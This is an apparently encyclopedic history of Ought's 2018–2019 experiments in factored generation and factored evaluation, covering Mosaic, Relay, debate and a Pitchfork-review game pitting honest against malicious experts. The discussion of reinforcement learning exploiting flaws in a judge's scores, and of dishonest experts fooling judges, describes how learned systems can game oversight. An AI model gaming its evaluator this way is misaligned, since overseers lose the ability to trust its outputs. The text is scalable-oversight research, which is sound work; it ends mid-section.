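# Ought's October 2019 progress update and its move from factored generation to factored evaluation

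## Ought's first experiments in splitting up tasks, 2018 to early 2019

Ought was a non-profit research lab in San Francisco that studied how people, and eventually machines, might answer hard questions by dividing up the thinking. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford University's Computation and Cognition lab, founded and led it. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* records a grant of $525,000 in May 2018 to the then-new organisation, whose mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Over the next two years, the lab ran experiments in which volunteers and paid contractors worked on questions while each saw only a small part of the material.

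Ought's participants at first produced answers by splitting up tasks. From March 2019, they instead split up the work of judging other people's answers. *What we do and why* (2019), Ought's progress update of 28 October 2019, describes the change and what the lab had learned by then. The 2018 experiments were all of the earlier kind, and they were small. Ought (2018), in its update of 31 December that year, reported that they took about 100 hours of participants' time, split evenly between two web apps, Mosaic and Relay.

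### The problem and the proposed method

In a June 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, Stuhlmüller used the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Many experts could help, and perhaps machine-learning systems could too. But if these experts care only about the score or fee they get for their answer, the asker needs a scoring method that rewards the most helpful answer most, which is hard to arrange. The asker can't simply wait for the results, which may take ten years to arrive and be difficult to interpret. Checking the experts' reasoning is no easier, because people consult experts who know more than they do.

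A game of Go doesn't have this problem, because anyone can see who won. Machine learning had made its progress on tasks like this, which have a clear measure of success, and Stuhlmüller wanted similar help with questions such as which charitable causes to support.

The talk of experts and incentives came to the fore in 2019. A year earlier Ought described its aim more broadly, as finding "scalable" ways for machine learning to support thinking and reflection, by which it meant ways that improve as models and computing power improve, without more data from humans. The route it chose to study was factored cognition: solving a hard problem by splitting the thinking into small pieces, each done by someone who does not see the whole. (Ought later widened the term, and renamed what it was doing in 2018 "factored generation".)

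*Factored Cognition*, Ought's page on the project, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes and a computer can answer many questions, but can't learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person is then given 100 assistants, who are equally capable and motivated copies of them. Each assistant also has fifteen minutes, but works so fast that the answers come back at once. Ought called this a one-step amplification. In the next step, each assistant also has 100 assistants, which puts 10,000 people on the second level, and further levels are added in the same way. Nobody thinks for longer than fifteen minutes. The question is what the whole group could and could not answer.

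Iterated amplification, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is a way to use training to approximate what a person could do with thousands of fast copies of themselves. A human answers questions with help from copies of the current AI system, and developers train a new system on the answers this team gives. Copies of the new system then assist the human in the next round, so each round has an effect similar to adding another level of helpers. Christiano proposed this as an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The hope is that a system built from small pieces of human thinking will stay closer to what people would endorse than one trained only to meet a target.

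All of this assumes that hard thinking can be split into small pieces. If it can't, adding more assistants won't help, however good the training is. Ought could test this assumption without waiting for better AI. It explained in 2019 that machine-learning systems were not yet advanced enough for open-ended reasoning, so human participants took the roles it expected machines to fill later. A record of people thinking in small explicit steps might also serve as training data. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 paper that called for more work of this kind, named Ought's project as an earlier example. But in a comment on an earlier talk of his, Stuhlmüller wrote that factored cognition is a research question about whether and how thinking can be decomposed, and that an approach to alignment would need other components even if the answer were yes.

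In one sense the answer was already yes. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a question-answering program called Affable that stores human actions and reuses them when the same situation comes up again. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language that can express any computation. According to Ought, a person had to work through only two short expressions before the program could evaluate all later ones by itself. So a system of questions and subquestions can carry out any procedure that somebody has spelled out. The experiments with participants were meant to test whether people who see only fragments of a problem can come up with the procedure.

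### Mosaic: questions in a tree

By the summer of 2018, Ought had tried factored cognition only in informal tests with a single user. These tests left out much of the difficulty, because someone who answers their own subquestion still remembers why they asked it. Ought planned to bring in about five people and have a human manager assign the work. Managing proved harder than expected, so Ought wrote an automatic scheduler for Mosaic instead.

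In Mosaic, every question had its own workspace, a page where a participant could write an answer or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opened a new workspace, which could produce subquestions of its own, forming a tree that branched from the top question. Participants saw one workspace at a time. The scheduler prevented two people from working on the same workspace at once, spread effort evenly over the top questions, and ensured that subquestions were answered before anyone finished the question above them. Each workspace also had a time budget for the work done in it, and a participant who asked a subquestion could pass some of that budget to it.

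Ought later illustrated this kind of experiment with a toy task, listing all the nouns in a sentence. One participant might cut the sentence in two and ask for the nouns in each half. Two others would each receive one half, without the rest of the sentence, and send back a list. The first workspace would then reappear with both lists in it, and whoever received it would combine them. Reading comprehension is harder to split up because the meaning of a line often depends on other parts of the passage, and a participant has to guess how much of that context to send with a subquestion.

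Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online in November and December 2018, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar organisations. The sessions totalled about 50 participant-hours, including time spent discussing strategy and giving feedback. In all but one session, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Every session except the last had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace. In the second session, participants worked on five top-level questions, which grew into five trees, while they discussed problems and tactics in a chat.

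Stuhlmüller later confirmed that the volunteers in Ought's early experiments knew the research background, including what amplification was and what problem it was meant to solve. He had chosen a small, informed group because he wanted good feedback on the set-up and thought it was easy to do "busywork" that reveals nothing about the question of interest. The sessions are therefore weak evidence of how ordinary contractors would have coped.

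### Relay: one puzzle, many hands

Mosaic had a particular theory of how to divide up thinking built into it, and Relay dropped that theory to see what people would do if they didn't have to use subquestions. Buck Shlegeris came up with the idea, and Ben Goldhaber wrote the software and ran the experiments. Participants worked in sequence on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that take both some insight and a working computer program to solve. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes that player left, and the next one took over the notes and the code. A relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

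Ought reported that, by the end of December, 98 people had signed up and spent a total of about 47 hours making 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, of which they solved 4.

The low number of solved puzzles may partly reflect how thinly the effort was spread. Puzzles got about 70 minutes of work on average, and 15 of the 40 had fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) estimated that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. A lone programmer might well have failed to solve some of the 36 unsolved puzzles in the time spent on them.

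According to GreaterWrong's *Ought*, an index of posts about the lab, Goldhaber and Evans published this account on 17 July 2020, some twenty months after the games of September to November 2018. Its totals differ slightly from the earlier ones (103 volunteers and 48 hours), with the same 4 puzzles solved out of 40. Its examples are more useful. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, the players built quickly on one another's work and reached the correct answer. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, they made 13 separate attempts and reached an answer that was off by only one in the eighth decimal place, which still counted as unsolved.

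In the longest and most instructive chain, forty-one players worked in turn for close to seven hours and made substantial progress on a puzzle about pandigital step numbers. But a faulty line of code, which misrecorded the first digit of a number, was still there when the last player took over. Nobody could find it in a ten-minute turn because they had inherited so much work. A lack of total time doesn't explain this well, but the short turns do seem to be part of the problem. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the puzzle and the whole program, and no player had time to do that.

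Messy notes also slowed players down. In a comment on Goldhaber and Evans's post, one participant remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took the participant the full ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. For example, one puzzle needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

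Ought had noticed much of this by December 2018. A good player had to resist the urge to spend the whole turn on the solution, and use part of it to help the next person by restating the problem more simply or tidying the notes. People usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this, and most did not stay long enough. Skill also varied widely, and some volunteers could not have solved a Project Euler problem under any conditions, so it was hard to tell whether a given failure was due to splitting up the task.

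Near the top of their post, Goldhaber and Evans state without qualification that the relay approach was less efficient than having one person work alone. Further down, they say only that it was "probably" less efficient for inexperienced players on this type of puzzle, since they never ran a rigorous comparison. Their data support only the weaker claim. Asked in the comments about the larger scientific question, Goldhaber replied that he didn't think there was much to conclude, because the choice of puzzles, the make-up of the teams or the software could each have been at fault.

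### The lessons of December 2018

Time was the main obstacle in Mosaic. Reading comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours when a group worked on them in pieces. Ought did not say whether these were hours on the clock or total hours of labour. Since the sessions lasted only an hour, participants finished just a few of the questions they started. Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time. This is plausible, but no session ran long enough to test it.

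Ought's remedy was the oracle, a participant with full background information and an unlimited budget who answers a subquestion directly, so that nobody has to work through that part of the tree. Oracles took the subquestions that people could clearly answer by splitting them further, from which Ought expected to learn least, and left the doubtful ones to everyone else. This saves a great deal of work but limits what a finished tree can show. Because the oracle has seen everything, its answers are no evidence of whether people who each saw only a fragment could have produced them. Somebody has to judge in advance that the skipped branches would have succeeded.

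The 90-second limit was a more practical mistake. It forced people to break up their thinking, but it also made them frantic, and Ought suspected that this made the questions harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer a limit on text, under which a workspace could take in and send out no more than 400 characters and the participant could think for as long as necessary. This keeps the pieces small without rushing people. Ought had little evidence for the comparison, with six sessions under time pressure and one without.

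Participants also needed shared norms. For example, someone with a subquestion that looked hopeless could spend the remaining time budget on it anyway or return the time for use elsewhere in the tree. Either choice may be sensible, but people who delegate work to strangers need to know which to expect. The participants collected proposals in a shared document but had not yet settled on rules that everyone followed. Ought's experience with both Mosaic and Relay suggested using lasting teams, whose members could get better at splitting problems and learn what to expect of each other.

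Stuhlmüller was reluctant to comment on the big question, but wrote that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was confident that his participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with some more practice and more time per question. But this would only show skill at one type of question, and he thought the experiments had likely not yet reached "the hard core of factored cognition". For training data, Ought would eventually want to split tasks much more finely, closer to algorithms for reasoning with concepts.

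Ought called all of this work "exploratory", meaning that the experiments aimed only to improve the apps, the strategies and the choice of questions, not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. It expected that to remain true for at least a few more months. Its first priority for 2019 was to run more experiments with several users at once and to reach the point where these experiments could provide such evidence.

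## Why Ought turned to breaking down evaluation

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and began asking them to choose between answers. In Ought's example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, a participant sees two answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one. A participant who can't decide directly may ask subquestions, which other participants settle in the same way. Ought used the term "factored evaluation" for deciding which of several answers is better by splitting the judgment into smaller questions.

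In October 2019, Ought began using "factored cognition" to cover both factored generation and factored evaluation. In August, people outside Ought were still contrasting factored evaluation with factored cognition, as if the second term meant only splitting up tasks.

Stuhlmüller told an audience in June 2019 that the new design had taken roughly six months of iteration. Ought's October update gives four reasons for the switch, some stronger than others.

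### Using experts as they are

If an expert can already give a good answer, nobody needs to rebuild that ability out of small pieces. The Mosaic sessions had put great effort into doing this for reading questions that one person could answer in a few minutes. Ought also wanted to use machine-learning systems trained end to end, which learn to give good answers without anyone prescribing the intermediate steps, as long as people could evaluate the answers.

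Using experts as they are makes sense only if the evaluation is reliable, and Ought did not yet know whether it would be. In 2018, part of the appeal of factored cognition was that people could endorse each small step of the reasoning. An end-to-end system offers no such assurance, so all of it has to come from the evaluation. An expert who wants only a high score will give whatever answer the judge scores highly, even if it contains errors the judge can't see.

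### When checking is easier than answering

Ought's second reason was that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and its example was Sudoku. Solving a puzzle can take a long time, but a person can check the solution by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. They don't need to know how the solver found it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compared this to the difference in computer science between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, those whose solutions it can check quickly. People can teach a machine a task by demonstration if they can do it themselves. If they can't, as with a backflip in a robot's unfamiliar body, they may still recognise success. But for some questions they can't do even that, because the answer has a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

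Many open-ended questions are like this. Irving and colleagues use the example of where to go on vacation. Someone who sees only the answer "Alaska" can't tell whether there is a better destination. It helps to see a rival answer, such as Bali, which sounds warmer. But the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Then it turns out that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each new fact changes which answer looks better, and the traveller can't know whether another one is coming.

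Checking a result can even be harder than producing it. Christiano gave the example of an AI system asked to draw an original picture. The system needs to look at only one existing picture to copy it with a few changes, but a judge would have to compare the result with every picture in existence to be sure that it is original.

Sudoku is therefore a poor guide to decisions such as whether to have laser eye surgery. In his talk, Stuhlmüller acknowledged that two opposite recommendations about the operation may look equally good to the patient. He proposed starting with questions whose answers the patient can judge, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, or which ones the latest clinical trial mentions. A patient who can reward good answers to these questions can use them to judge answers to slightly harder questions, and so work up to the decision. Factored evaluation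 is an attempt to make answers easy to check when they aren't already, so the ease of checking was only partly a reason to run the experiments and was also a hypothesis for them to test.

### Trees, oracles and adversaries

Ought had also found that factored generation needed extremely large trees for any task of interesting complexity. Oracles could replace whole branches, but somebody had to decide which ones. Ought considered giving this choice to an adversary, who wins by finding a case where splitting up the task doesn't work. The adversary has an incentive to pick the weakest branch, so nobody has to guess in advance which one that is. This set-up, in which experts answer subquestions directly and an opponent attacks the answers, is already close to factored evaluation.

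The paper by Irving and colleagues helps explain why an opponent saves so much work. It proposes debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below a million. Checking her total directly would mean testing every number. In a debate, she must also state how many there are below half a million, which fixes the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

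The judge has followed one path through a tree with a million endpoints. That path is good evidence about the rest only if Bob is good at finding errors, since a mistake he overlooks will go undetected. The method also depends on how the parts combine. Counts add up, so an error in the total must also appear in one of the parts. Irving and colleagues were less sure that the method would work for judgments that weigh several lines of evidence in a more complicated way.

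The argument is a stronger reason to use adversaries than to expect small trees, and Ought's evaluation trees also grew very large. But William Saunders, who joined Ought as a research intern in May 2019, thought evaluation was easier to study with human participants, partly because the experiments could use experts who had the full information.

### A learner that can't copy its teacher

The remaining reason for the switch is the strongest, and it concerns how machines are trained. In imitation learning, a system learns to behave more like a teacher from examples of what the teacher did. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things out and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Factored generation produces demonstrations for a system to imitate, whereas factored evaluation produces judgments of which answer is better,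 and these can serve as a reward.

A demonstration is enough if the learner can copy it exactly. If the learner can only copy it imperfectly, somebody also has to supply a measure of how far each attempt is from the demonstration. Suppose the teacher lists the nouns in a sentence as "dog, ball, garden", and the learner can manage only "dog, ball" or "dog, ball, garden, quickly". Each attempt is off by one word, and the teacher's list doesn't show whether a missing noun is worse than a false one, because that depends on what the list is for.

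The obvious measures of imitation can go badly wrong. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about three seconds 95% of the time, and in the other 5% of trials the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't stack the blocks that fast, but it can either stack them in ten seconds or fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

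This is because a robot that always fails does the same thing as its teacher 5% of the time, while a robot that stacks slowly never does. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, can also favour the robot that always fails. Averaged over the robot's behaviour, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, if the robot always fails. It is infinite if the robot always stacks slowly, because the teacher never does that.

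A person who scored the finished towers would avoid this problem. For blocks, a designer could also choose a better measure of similarity, such as one that compares where the blocks end up and ignores how long it took. Such a measure is much harder to find for written answers, because adding the word "not" barely changes the text but reverses its meaning.

Better learners don't solve the problem, because in iterated amplification the teacher improves too, as the human gets better assistants in each round. Christiano mainly had this case in mind. After enough rounds, the human and the assistants together can do things that a single new model can't reproduce. From then on, imitation gives good results only with a sophisticated notion of what counts as a close copy.

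Christiano had also looked for ways to keep imitation. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human does the task in a way that the learner can copy. The human and the learner each try to pass for the other, while a second AI system tries to tell their attempts apart. In the block example, the person would have to stack the blocks slowly. But this works only if the two can do the task in a similar way, which they can't if, for example, one can only walk and the other can only crawl. Finding a method that the learner can copy may also be much harder than doing the task.

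### Two systems, and flaws in the judge

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned the switch in August 2019. Factored generation requires developers to train only a system that does the task, while factored evaluation requires them to train one that evaluates well and then another that does the task, unless they train one system for both. Shah added that factored generation would presumably have an advantage if doing a task and evaluating it require different ways of splitting it up. Sudoku is such a task, since practice at checking the 27 rows, columns and boxes teaches little about how to find the missing digits.

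The extra system doesn't necessarily make the finished product slower. Irving and colleagues point out that a system trained through debate can give its answer without holding a debate each time, and the same could be true of factored evaluation. Most of the extra work would then happen during training. Shah thought the switch would be useful if reinforcement learning worked significantly better than imitation, and the block-stacking argument is a reason to expect that it would when a learner can't match its teacher.

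Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, found that argument helpful but worried that reinforcement learning would exploit errors in the judge's evaluations. Suppose a flaw in the evaluation gives some bad answer a very high score. With enough attempts, the learner will produce that answer, and training will then make it more likely. If the chance of producing it is one in a million per attempt, there is about a 95% chance that the learner will produce it within three million attempts. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the learner finds the answer through trial and error. Dai thought at the time that the problems with imitation might be less serious and easier to solve.

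*Against mimicry* acknowledges that imitation is attractive here because a perfect copy of a person never does anything the person wouldn't do, which rules out most catastrophes. Christiano objects that an imperfect copy comes with no such guarantee. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defended the safety of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examined six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would pose an extinction risk, and explained why they thought each one was mistaken.

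Christiano replied to Dai that developers could limit the damage by meeting the learner halfway or by keeping its behaviour close to an attempted imitation. But he thought they would have to fix the flaws anyway, because a competitive AI system needs to search many possible actions for the one with the highest score, and this search can exploit flaws too. Iterated amplification also magnifies any searching the humans in it do, even when training uses only imitation.

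Saunders took a similar view. In February 2019, before he joined Ought, he had compared the two kinds of training in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, posted under the name William_S (2019). When Dai raised the same worry in the comments, Saunders agreed that it was a problem, but said it applied to both kinds. He hoped that the evaluator could use more computing power as the learner tried more answers, or reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. Nobody had yet shown that either idea would work.

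Dai was not fully persuaded. A human or AI overseer who searches for a good action knows the situation and can decide how many options to try and which to avoid, whereas reinforcement learning searches blindly, under whatever limits its designers set beforehand. Christiano therefore seems right that flaws need to be fixed, but the choice of training method still seems to affect how soon a system finds them. Ought's new experiments were somewhat relevant because some participants tried to get bad answers past the judge, but even a clever person can try far fewer answers than a training process can.

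Saunders was most optimistic about combining the two methods. Human demonstrations can give a system a good start and make its behaviour less surprising, while rewards can improve on demonstrations that are poor or hard to copy. For example, a system might use rewards to learn which actions to choose, and learn to judge those actions by imitating a team of humans and AI assistants. Ought called factored evaluation the better research direction "for now" and expected to test combinations later, since deployed systems would probably use both approaches or some other mechanism with the advantages of each.

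## The 2019 experiment with judges and experts

To test factored evaluation, Ought needed experts who knew more than the judge, so it let the experts read a text that the judge couldn't see. One advantage of this setup is that anyone can read the text afterwards and see who was right. Debate researchers also came to use such tests. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk, describes experts who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and judges who can't see it.

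### The rules

In the October 2019 version, the judge has to decide what a reviewer for Pitchfork, an online music magazine, thinks of an album. The judge may read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, so can never read the whole review. Two experts who can read all of it each offer an answer. One is honest, and the other is malicious and tries to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge doesn't know which is which.

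Before deciding, the judge may ask up to six questions. The experts can give different answers to each question, and a new judge, working under the same limits, picks the answer that seems honest. That answer goes back to the judge who asked. The new judge may also ask questions, which other judges settle in the same way, but every branch has to end with a judge who picks an answer without asking any.

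Experts can make any argument they like, but they cannot lie about a quote or its position in the text. A malicious expert can still quote selectively. For example, if a sentence in a review says that fans will call the album a masterpiece and that they will be wrong, the malicious expert can quote only the first half, and the honest expert then has to supply the rest.

If the judges at the bottom of the tree always pick the honest answer, the judges above them receive only honest answers, and so on up to the root question. This works only if a few quotes are enough to settle the questions at the bottom, and honest answers to at most six questions are enough to settle each question above. If either condition fails, the malicious expert can win, and the judge above then receives a wrong answer.

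More than 60 people took part. Together they worked more than 150 hours a week, more than all of the 2018 experiments had used. Contractors earned $25 an hour and worked remotely, taking their turns at any time of day. Ought wanted them to stay for at least a few months and work 5 to 20 hours a week, because it expected people to need practice. The average was closer to two and a half hours a week.

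Stuhlmüller said in a June 2019 talk that the malicious expert's reward depended on tricking the judge, while the honest expert was told to be accurate and helpful but got no reward for winning. Ought relied on the honest experts to do the right thing, though Stuhlmüller expected to reward them in the long run. The experiment could therefore show whether an honest expert beats a dishonest one, but not that the incentives make people honest. If honest experts do win, an expert who cares only about winning would have a reason to be honest.

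Ought also made the contest deliberately uneven. Rohin Shah, who summarised Ought's update in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, explained that the malicious expert had many advantages that the honest one lacked. Ought wanted a set-up in which the judge picks the honest answer however capable the malicious expert is. Human players may not find the best tricks, so the advantages compensated for their limited ability. A loss for the honest expert is therefore hard to interpret, because the advantages may have been too large, whereas consistent wins would have been much stronger evidence.

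### Project Habakkuk

In the same talk, Stuhlmüller worked through an example based on a long Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The judge, who hasn't read the article, must decide whether, according to the article, the project could have worked. One expert answers that it would have failed because the approach had fundamental problems. The other answers that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Both answers sound reasonable to someone who knows nothing about the project.

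The judge might begin by asking for the best argument that the project could have worked. The answer is that *MythBusters*, a television programme that tests popular beliefs, proved that people can build a boat out of pykrete. The judge then asks how strong this argument is. One expert calls it strong, and the other says that some claims refute it. The judge can't choose between these answers either, but can ask about a particular claim, in this case that the *MythBusters* team didn't think the method would work at scale. The judge can ask whether this claim would refute the argument if it were true, and whether it is true.

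A judge can settle this by comparing a quote from each expert. One expert quotes a passage in which the team concludes that pykrete is bulletproof. The other quotes a passage in which the team builds a small boat but doubts that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. Only the second passage answers the question, and a judge can see this without knowing anything else about Project Habakkuk. The claim is therefore true, the argument for the project is weak, and the first judge has a reason to prefer the answer that the project would have failed.

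The reason isn't conclusive, because there may be other arguments for the project, and the judge has to trust that the experts gave the best one. The article also happens to contain a passage that answers the last question almost directly, but a reviewer who conveys an opinion through the tone of several paragraphs may leave no such passage to quote. Stuhlmüller used the example only to show how the method works, and he didn't think the judge's opening question was necessarily the best one.

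### How it differed from debate

The experiment resembled debate, except that each of Ought's judges saw only one question and the material needed to answer it, whereas a debate judge usually reads the whole exchange before deciding. In its report on a follow-up experiment, Ought (2020) called step-by-step judging by different people the main difference from debate.

Irving and colleagues had already considered a judge who can understand only three consecutive statements at a time in a debate of 100. In theory, such a judge can still do well. An amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and looking at the final score, without understanding the strategy. But judging this way feels less natural, and Irving and colleagues thought people might make more mistakes.

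The two methods also differ in who decides what to discuss. In a debate, the debaters know the subject and choose the points, whereas in Ought's experiment the judge chose the questions while knowing less than anyone else. Irving and colleagues had thought debate seemed to have an advantage because it can work even when nobody could come up with good enough subquestions.

### The search for good questions

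Ought first set up the experiment as a game. It expected that participants who knew the rules and received feedback would discover which questions to ask as more of them tried to win. Some interesting norms and tactics emerged, but many of the ways participants split up questions suited only the rules of the game or Pitchfork reviews. For example, a player might learn that reviewers tend to give their verdict in the last paragraph, and ask for a quote from there. This tactic could win games but wouldn't help with other kinds of questions, such as whether to have laser eye surgery.

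Ought's own staff also found it hard to devise good strategies. They concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on the problem, rather than an occasional hour, and that it helped to know some probability and logic. When recruiting participants, Ought had expected skill with language to matter more than skill with mathematics or engineering.

Four strategies seemed worth developing. Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, splits each answer into separate claims. If an answer states that the reviewer admires the lyrics but finds the production dull, the judge asks about each separately. The experts provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. This makes it harder to hide a false claim among true ones, but someone still has to weigh all the claims at the end.

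In Liam Donovan's Malicious Credences, the experts state how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of the answers are likely to be misleading, then give the evidence that will most help the judge. A malicious expert can lie about these probabilities, so they are probably most useful for finding where the experts disagree.

Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always start by asking the experts for a procedure for choosing between the two answers, and then carry it out. This gives the hardest part of the judge's work to the experts, who have read the text. But the experts may propose different procedures. Another judge then has to choose between them, and by the same rule has to ask for a procedure for choosing procedures. At some point, a judge has to recognise the better procedure without help.

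Saunders also proposed Factored Justification, which Ought listed together with Mati Roy's Factored Explanation. The experts start by writing a complete argument for each answer, in a standard format where smaller claims support larger ones. Judges then check the two arguments. Because the experts commit to their whole arguments in advance, they can't adapt them to suit each new question. Ought thought none of the four strategies was sufficient by itself.

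A team at OpenAI was having similar trouble with debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019. Like Ought, the team tried questions about a hidden text, but it settled on physics problems because these involve concepts unfamiliar to the judge. At first, debaters could write whatever they wanted. Dishonest debaters evaded questions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments, and the debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then required debaters to split their arguments into claims and pursue one disputed claim at a time.

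This supports Ought's conclusion that free play isn't enough, but it isn't independent confirmation. Elizabeth Barnes and Long Ouyang of the OpenAI team gave Ought regular feedback on its experiments, Christiano was on Ought's board, and Akbaba took part in both projects.

Barnes and colleagues also ran into a problem with ambiguous words. In a debate about a melting iceberg with air trapped inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air. A dishonest debater could use one meaning to defend one step of an argument and the other to defend the next. A debate judge can at least look back at the earlier rounds. The problem may be worse in factored evaluation, where different judges check the two steps, because each may correctly accept their own step without seeing that the meaning has changed.

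### Mistakes and voting

Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage and picked the wrong answer. The malicious expert could then win without having found a good trick. Ought's first remedy was ensembling, or giving the same small task to several people, who in this case voted on the answer.

Small error rates matter because they compound over many steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of error, and any error spoiled the result, the chance of getting through 42 steps successfully would be 0.95⁴², or about 12%. These conditions are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.

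Suppose three judges vote on each step. The majority is wrong only if at least two judges are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one error in 42 steps falls to about 26%. With five judges it falls to about 5%, but the judging takes five times as much work as with one judge.

In practice, a judge may reach the right decision despite one bad answer to a subquestion. But errors are unlikely to be independent when a malicious expert is trying to cause them. If an answer is misleading enough to fool 60% of judges, a majority of three will accept it about 65% of the time, so voting makes things slightly worse, although it works well against careless mistakes. How much voting could help therefore depended on how often judges disagreed and why, and Ought did not measure their disagreement until January 2020.

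### Trees that didn't finish

Each judge who can't decide may add six questions to the tree. If every judge uses all six, the first two levels contain 42 subquestions, and the third adds another 216. In an extreme example Ought gave, participants worked on one tree for more than two months. They asked 42 subquestions, and 22 people completed 195 assignments, but nobody selected an answer to the root question.

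That is between four and five assignments per question, which is unsurprising because each question needs expert answers and a judge, who may have to return after asking something. Some of the two months was presumably spent waiting, since people took their turns when it suited them. But an unfinished tree can't show whether a strategy leads to the right answer, however good the individual steps are.

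Ought therefore introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest and malicious experts agree to explore only one path down the tree and yield to each other's answers everywhere else. For example, if a judge asks six questions about a review, the experts might dispute only the one about the album's production. A full tree with six questions per judge and four levels has 1,554 subquestions, but a single path through it has four disputed ones.

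As in debate, judges test only one path through the tree, so the result is good evidence only if that path leads to the flaw in the malicious expert's case. The malicious expert would prefer to avoid that flaw, so having the opponents agree on the path requires some cooperation from the malicious expert. Barnes and colleagues faced the same choice in their debates and let the malicious debater pick which disputed claim to pursue. They meant this to be conservative, since a method that works under this rule should also work under a fairer one.

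The honest expert also has to know where the flaw is. Barnes and colleagues described how a dishonest debater could present a very large argument containing a small error. An opponent who knows the error exists but can't find it has nothing specific to challenge. This is less of a problem with a short album review, which the honest expert can reread in a few minutes. It would matter more in the harder tests Stuhlmüller had in mind, where the experts have read a whole book or are physicists.

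### Ought's plans in October 2019

In June, Stuhlmüller had hoped to get relatively conclusive evidence over the next year or so on whether the method could work for limited sets of questions. In October, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably for reading comprehension. It gave no figure for how often judges had chosen the honest answer.

Ought now planned to have its staff devise the strategies and then test whether participants could carry them out. This would help separate losses caused by a bad strategy from losses caused by a judge not following it properly, which the game had mixed together. The tests would start with single-layer trees, and Ought wanted robust results at each stage before going further. These trees finish quickly and would show how often a single step goes wrong, which the calculation above had to assume. Ought would still need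 larger trees later to see what happens when a judge relies on another judge's mistake, which single-layer trees can't show.

To make the experiments more rigorous, Ought assembled a review board of ten academics, including professors at Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley. It was also building a new web app, Mosaic2, because it had designed its earlier app, Mosaic, for factored generation. In Mosaic2, researchers could specify how participants interact, which let them run factored evaluation, factored generation or debate without building a separate app for each.

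Ought still planned to automate all the participants' work eventually. In early trials with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, it built a system that split up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. The system correctly answered about 30% of a standard set of such questions. On estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, the model's steps matched a human's 15% of the time. Language models soon became much better at breaking down questions, and *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) described the subquestions its model wrote as "generally sensible".

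Shah considered the October update "distinct progress" but thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support big conclusions. He did infer from participants' trouble finding good strategies that the people who oversee AI systems would need training to give the right kind of feedback. He was particularly looking forward to Ought's next update, which he hoped would report experiments powerful enough to support firmer conclusions.

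## The January 2020 follow-up and Ought's later accounts

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in which William Saunders and colleagues described an experiment that followed the October plans. Staff devised the strategy, participants carried it out, and the trees were small enough to finish. Much as in Saunders's Factored Justification, an expert wrote out a whole argument in advance, and the judges rated its steps, whereas judges had previously chosen their own questions.

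### Arguments about film reviews

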